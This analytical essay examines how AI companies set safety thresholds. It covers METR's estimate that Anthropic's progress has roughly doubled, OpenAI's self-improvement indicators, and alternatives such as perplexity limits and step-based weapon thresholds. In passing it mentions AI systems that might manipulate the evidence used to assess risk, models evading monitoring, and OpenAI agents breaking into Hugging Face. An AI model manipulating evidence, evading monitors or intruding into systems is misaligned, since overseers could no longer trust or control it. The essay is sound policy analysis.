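
Anthropic's policy distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling the rate of progress. Its example measures progress by "effective" scale, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If both grow threefold in a year, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

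Researchers mainly improve the algorithms. If computing power still grows only threefold, the algorithms must improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it would require nine times as much labour. Under these assumptions, gains in researchers' output have the following effects:

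| Gain in researchers' output | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 3.6 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The team whose model speeds up 80% of its work tenfold would therefore increase the pace of progress by less than 50%. It could not double the pace even if the model did that 80% instantly. By the earlier formula, a ninefold gain requires the model to speed up at least 89% of the work. So a company can reach Anthropic's pace threshold without replacing anyone, but probably only after AI has changed nearly everything its researchers do.

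These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Cotra herself estimates that labour would need to increase about 4 to 9 times at the start of an acceleration. She thinks the figure may now be closer to 10, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner and each later improvement takes more work.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR had a chance to compare such reasoning with Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models.

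METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

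The estimate depends on which models the analysis includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Adding models from other developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

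METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

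The findings are consistent with AI speeding up research without replacing researchers. AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

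Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one employee told METR that staff now tested far more ideas with AI's help. Before, they left some experiments out because setting up a single one could take one or two days. In informal emoji polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A twelvefold gain in output would be compatible with a doubling of progress under Cotra's assumptions, but both figures are rough and their agreement could be a coincidence.

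Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

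### What a doubling on the index means

An index made from benchmark scores is thus now evidence of whether a company has crossed a real threshold. The index must do more than rank models, because judging whether progress is "twice as fast" requires comparing the distances between scores.

Suppose the score of a company's best model rises from 130 to 140 in one year and from 140 to 159 in the next. Progress appears to be 1.9 times as fast in the second year. But if each point above 140 represents half as much improvement as a point below it, the second year's 19 points equal 9.5 of the earlier ones, and progress has slowed slightly, even though the models rank in the same order.

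Lewis raises this objection to treating the Epoch index as a ruler, and METR's checks suggest how much it matters. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. The published confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from these assumptions.

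The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed significantly. If that pace was 20% faster than METR's baseline, an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. Even a perfect index would measure only general ability, so the ability to replace researchers needs separate tests. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 15, 2026* (2026) reported that Model 2, an unreleased system in Anthropic's August Risk Report, beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 points on one such test, CoBench v2. The article put the threshold for replacing researchers at 85%.

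The index is still better evidence than a staff poll, because it measures what the models can do. It also supports METR's conclusion that progress has probably accelerated, since the estimates under the alternative assumptions were all above 1. But it cannot reliably distinguish an acceleration of 1.7 from one of 2.

### The August report and the November declaration

That distinction mattered in Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

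Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, said the company was less sure of this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

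Under the "cannot rule out" rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, the research threshold would have counted as met in August 2026, because both Anthropic and METR thought a doubling was plausible.

Zinner traces how Anthropic changed its position in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

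A day before the declaration, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The two statements are compatible because meeting either of the policy's two tests is enough to cross the threshold, and only the test of pace was met, not the comparison with human researchers.

This is unusually direct evidence for the strong claim that human comparisons can make safeguards start late. The same company assessed its research by both measures in the same month, and the measure of pace gave an earlier warning than the human comparison. But an earlier warning is better only if the acceleration is real and requires stronger safeguards now. The declaration depends on forecasts, and the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among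 the evidence it could not publish.

Waiting for firmer evidence also has a drawback, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Its policy also warns that AI systems may by then do much of the research used to assess risk, and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A company that starts keeping such records late will have less reliable evidence about the period it most needs to understand.

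### OpenAI's leading and lagging indicators

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has a similar pair of tests. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and the lagging indicator is a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

The first indicator should come earlier if a superhuman researcher appears before its discoveries have improved later models. But METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report applies here too, because research can speed up greatly before a model can do all of it. An agent that fails four-fifths of a researcher's coding tasks is far from a superhuman scientist, but it might already double that researcher's output, as in the earlier example. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company could double its pace while its models still fell well short of the first indicator.

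A company would meet the second indicator even later. A generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would have to take four weeks. If "several months" means four months, the company would make 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it met the condition. A company whose pace stayed at twice the 2024 rate would never meet it.

OpenAI can reply that the Critical level is for an extreme danger, and that its High level provides an earlier warning. A model reaches High when its effect, relative to a 2024 baseline, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This threshold still compares the model to a human, but it measures help instead of replacement, so an uneven model could meet it. However, there is a large gap between an assistant for everyone and a fivefold pace, and a doubling of progress falls somewhere inside it. Anthropic's policy has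 no lower level for AI research, though the company writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

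## Thresholds that do not depend on a human comparison

Anthropic might add earlier thresholds for AI research, and these need not mention researchers. OpenAI's top level for cyberattacks already describes what a model can accomplish instead of comparing it to a person. Under broader proposals for avoiding human comparisons, companies could rate tasks by the abilities they require, limit risk directly, or track how well models predict text. A useful threshold has to be measurable before any harm occurs, and it should follow from a threat model. It is also worth checking whether the measure still depends indirectly on a human comparison.

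### Rating tasks by what they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating what a task demands, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on every scale. A puzzle about what someone with a false belief will do might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

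The researchers ran 15 models on these questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they kept only the questions where no other demand was higher than the one on that scale, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the natural science questions right and had an ability of 4.3. Filling the test with copies of the hardest questions would lower the model's average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Unlike a factor score, a model's ability also stays the same when other models are added to the analysis.

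Comparing a task's demands with a model's abilities helps predict whether the model will succeed. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small program for each model to estimate its probability of success from a task's ratings. On familiar kinds of question, these programs distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best rival methods, but their probabilities were considerably more accurate. When they forecast a 70% chance of success, the actual success rate was closer to 70%. On new tasks and new benchmarks, they predicted substantially better than the best rival.

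A safety team could use this method to rate a step in a threat model without anyone attempting it. That would be an extrapolation, because the questions are all text from ordinary benchmarks, and a dangerous step may take weeks of work with equipment. The questions can also become too easy, even though the scales have no upper limit. If a model gets nearly every level-5 question right, its ability is somewhere above 5, and only harder questions can show where. However, *Scales++* (2025) used 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, so frequent testing need not be expensive.

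The scales still depend on people. The amount of work in a question is based on how long a fully competent person would need to answer it, and "everyday" knowledge is what most people in a society pick up. Zhou and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of five people, though they do not treat people as the gold standard. A threshold set at human level depends on people much more, because here people help to describe the tasks but no safeguard depends on whether a model matches them.

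### Separating breadth from level

An ability profile has too many numbers for a simple rule about which systems a law covers. José Hernández-Orallo, who worked on the demand scales, had earlier proposed a single figure for breadth with other colleagues. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, published in 2021, they separated how difficult the tasks are that a system can do from how consistently it does tasks of the same difficulty:

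capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h × ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

h is a task's difficulty, and ψ(h) is the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system completes. Suppose an even system completes every task up to difficulty 4, half of those between 4 and 6, and none harder, while an uneven system completes half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10.

| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
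|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 | √(26 − 25) = 1 | 1 |
| Uneven | 5 | √(50 − 25) = 5 | 0.2 |

A figure like this could let regulators measure "significant generality", the phrase in both the EU's AI Act and Google's framework, without comparing AI systems to people. Regulators would first have to agree on a scale of difficulty. A scale based on how often people fail a task or how long they take would still depend on a human comparison. Regulators could instead count the steps in a task's shortest solution, but nobody knows that number for most real tasks.

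Used as a warning of danger, the measure would flag the wrong system. The uneven system completes half the tasks at difficulty 9 while the even one completes none, so a rule that covered only systems with a generality above 0.5 would exempt the system more likely to carry out a difficult attack. A low figure is more useful for reminding evaluators that a model's failures on easy tasks are weak evidence of how it will do on hard ones.

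### Limits on the risk itself

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be, so it follows from a threat model more directly than any measure of ability does. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. They argue that fixed limits would help companies spend safety money consistently across different dangers, and would make it harder to decide after a test that the result was acceptable. But companies then have an incentive to produce low estimates, and someone has to decide how much risk a given benefit justifies.

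The larger problem is that the risk is hard to estimate. Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, but forecasters of AI catastrophes have very little history to draw on. Suppose a company estimates a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year by multiplying four factors, such as how many groups attempt an attack each year and what share of them get past the model's safeguards. If each factor could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result is typically uncertain by a factor of nine. If the errors all run the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 81, so the true risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 8 million. That range extends beyond both of the British limits, which are themselves a factor of 100 apart.

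Estimating how often an attack would succeed still depends on human ability, because forecasters need to know what attackers, whether novices or specialists, can do with the model. The largest laboratory trial so far could not establish whether models helped or hindered novices. Because such estimates are difficult, Koessler and colleagues would use risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds. They also want regulators to explore risk limits, since they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them.

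### Predicting text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, as a measure that needs no risk estimate or group of test-takers. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, then averaging the results, so a perfect predictor would score 0.

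The scores in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score back into a probability using the geometric mean.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
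| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one. The multiple could be anywhere from 4 to 10, depending on how the lines are fitted.

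Companies can measure loss early, before a model has learned to act as an assistant or an agent. Loss can also keep improving beyond human performance. Human work is still the standard, though, because a low loss means the model is good at predicting text written by people, lately with AI's help.

The main weakness of loss is that it misses reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for general capability. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss also changed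 little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how quickly a limit on loss would become outdated. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year at a constant loss. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued under a fixed limit. The result was similar for loss measured on code and on web pages. It may not hold for the largest companies' closed models, especially if a limit led them to put more effort into the later stages of training.

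OpenAI's loss fell suddenly, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's changed pace to match, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Researchers at METR suggest, only as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes.

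In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to OpenAI's proposal by publishing Anthropic's loss record. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions.

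No dangerous skill corresponds to a particular loss. A company could use a limit of 0.70 to decide when to stop, but not to judge whether the model could break into a bank or help someone make a weapon. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself listed this gap between loss and practical evaluations among the difficulties. They support a limit on loss as one part of a wider set of rules. Pachocki's proposal is more modest than a danger threshold. Developers would agree not to cross a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard.

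Forecasts of particular skills might fill part of the gap. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) found that a simple formula could predict accuracy on several popular benchmarks from the training budget, provided the ratio of training data to model size stayed fixed. If a similar formula worked for a hacking test, a company could estimate a model's hacking skill before training it, though later reinforcement learning could raise the skill above that estimate.

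Kaplan would add measures of finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure reintroduces a comparison with people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI development work is done by AI and how much by people, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

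### Naming the dangerous ability

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed using threat models to decide which AI abilities call for safeguards. A tripwire capability is one that would create a serious risk of catastrophe unless the developer had suitable protections. His candidates include helping people make weapons of mass destruction and automating AI research.

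In her 2025 essay *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that AI's abilities may stay very uneven as models improve. If she is right, a safeguard triggered only by all-round human ability might never take effect, even as models gain dangerous abilities one at a time. This is a reason to set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further the same year in *AGI is not a milestone*, arguing that no level of capability brings sudden effects, because a technology's effects depend on how quickly people and organisations adopt it. This is a good reason not to expect economic upheaval on the day a company announces AGI. It is a weaker objection to Karnofsky's tripwires, because an attacker can use a new ability without waiting for others to adopt it. OpenAI's agents, for example,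 broke into Hugging Face within days of starting to cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, which is a reason for thresholds to take account of a model's access to important systems, as Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI does.

Thresholds for misuse still need to describe a person, because how useful a model's help is depends on who receives it. Instructions that allow a trained biologist to finish a project may be useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. If a company removed the novice from its threshold, its evaluators would still have to choose a user when they designed the test, and outsiders would no longer know which one. Any limit meant to keep AI within people's power to supervise should also refer to human ability. The comparison is easier to drop when a model acts alone, such as when it breaks into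 a computer system, or when a threshold is based on whether the model surpasses experts at most tasks.

### A threshold rewritten as steps

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model can stand in for a rare specialist whom a well-funded team lacks. Analysts could instead list the steps at which the team would need the specialist. For each step, they would record how often the team succeeds with and without the model, and what an attempt costs. In this invented example, letters stand for the steps.

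| Step | Success per attempt without the model | Success per attempt with the model | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | $50,000 |
| B | 20% | 60% | $100,000 |
| C | 2% | 30% | $200,000 |
| D | 70% | 80% | $100,000 |
| All four, one attempt each | 0.2% | 13% | $450,000 |

The new threshold might apply to any model that gives such a team at least a 25% chance of completing every step for $2 million. With one attempt at each step, the team's chance with this model would be below 25%. But $1.15 million would pay for one attempt at A, three each at B and C, and two at D. If the attempts are independent, the team's chance rises to 53%, compared with 2% without the model. A test of whether the model could "replace the expert" might miss this, because a model that fails at step C seven times in ten would seem less reliable than a specialist.

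The list also shows that most of the added danger comes from step C, so the company could concentrate its safeguards there. A model with uneven abilities would count under this threshold even if it could not manage the whole project. Evaluators could test a harmless counterpart of each step separately, which would take less time than a trial of the entire project. For a step without a safe counterpart, they could use demand ratings. If equipment later became the main barrier, the success rates would show the change.

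These estimates are less precise than they look. A team that succeeds at B may be more likely to succeed at C, in which case multiplying the rates understates its chances. With one attempt at each step, the true figure could be as high as 30%, the success rate at the hardest step. Repeated attempts may all fail for the same reason, which would make 53% too high. Small errors also compound. If every success rate with the model were 1.3 times lower than measured, the chance of completing all four steps with one attempt at each would be almost three times lower.

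A list also covers only the routes its writers have thought of. This matters most for novel weapons, because nobody has a complete list of steps for a weapon that does not yet exist, and a model might find a way to avoid step C. Anthropic's wording would cover that model if it did the work the team needed a specialist for. Publishing a real list would also show attackers where others get stuck, so the company could share it only with trusted reviewers, and the public would have to rely on their judgment.

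The rewritten threshold no longer mentions the specialist, but it still refers to the team, so evaluators would have to recruit people like the team's members to measure the success rates. A company could keep the comparison with a specialist as its official threshold and treat the list as one way of meeting it, while also counting any unlisted route. It would then have to strengthen its safeguards for the model in the example, even though a team with a real specialist would do better.
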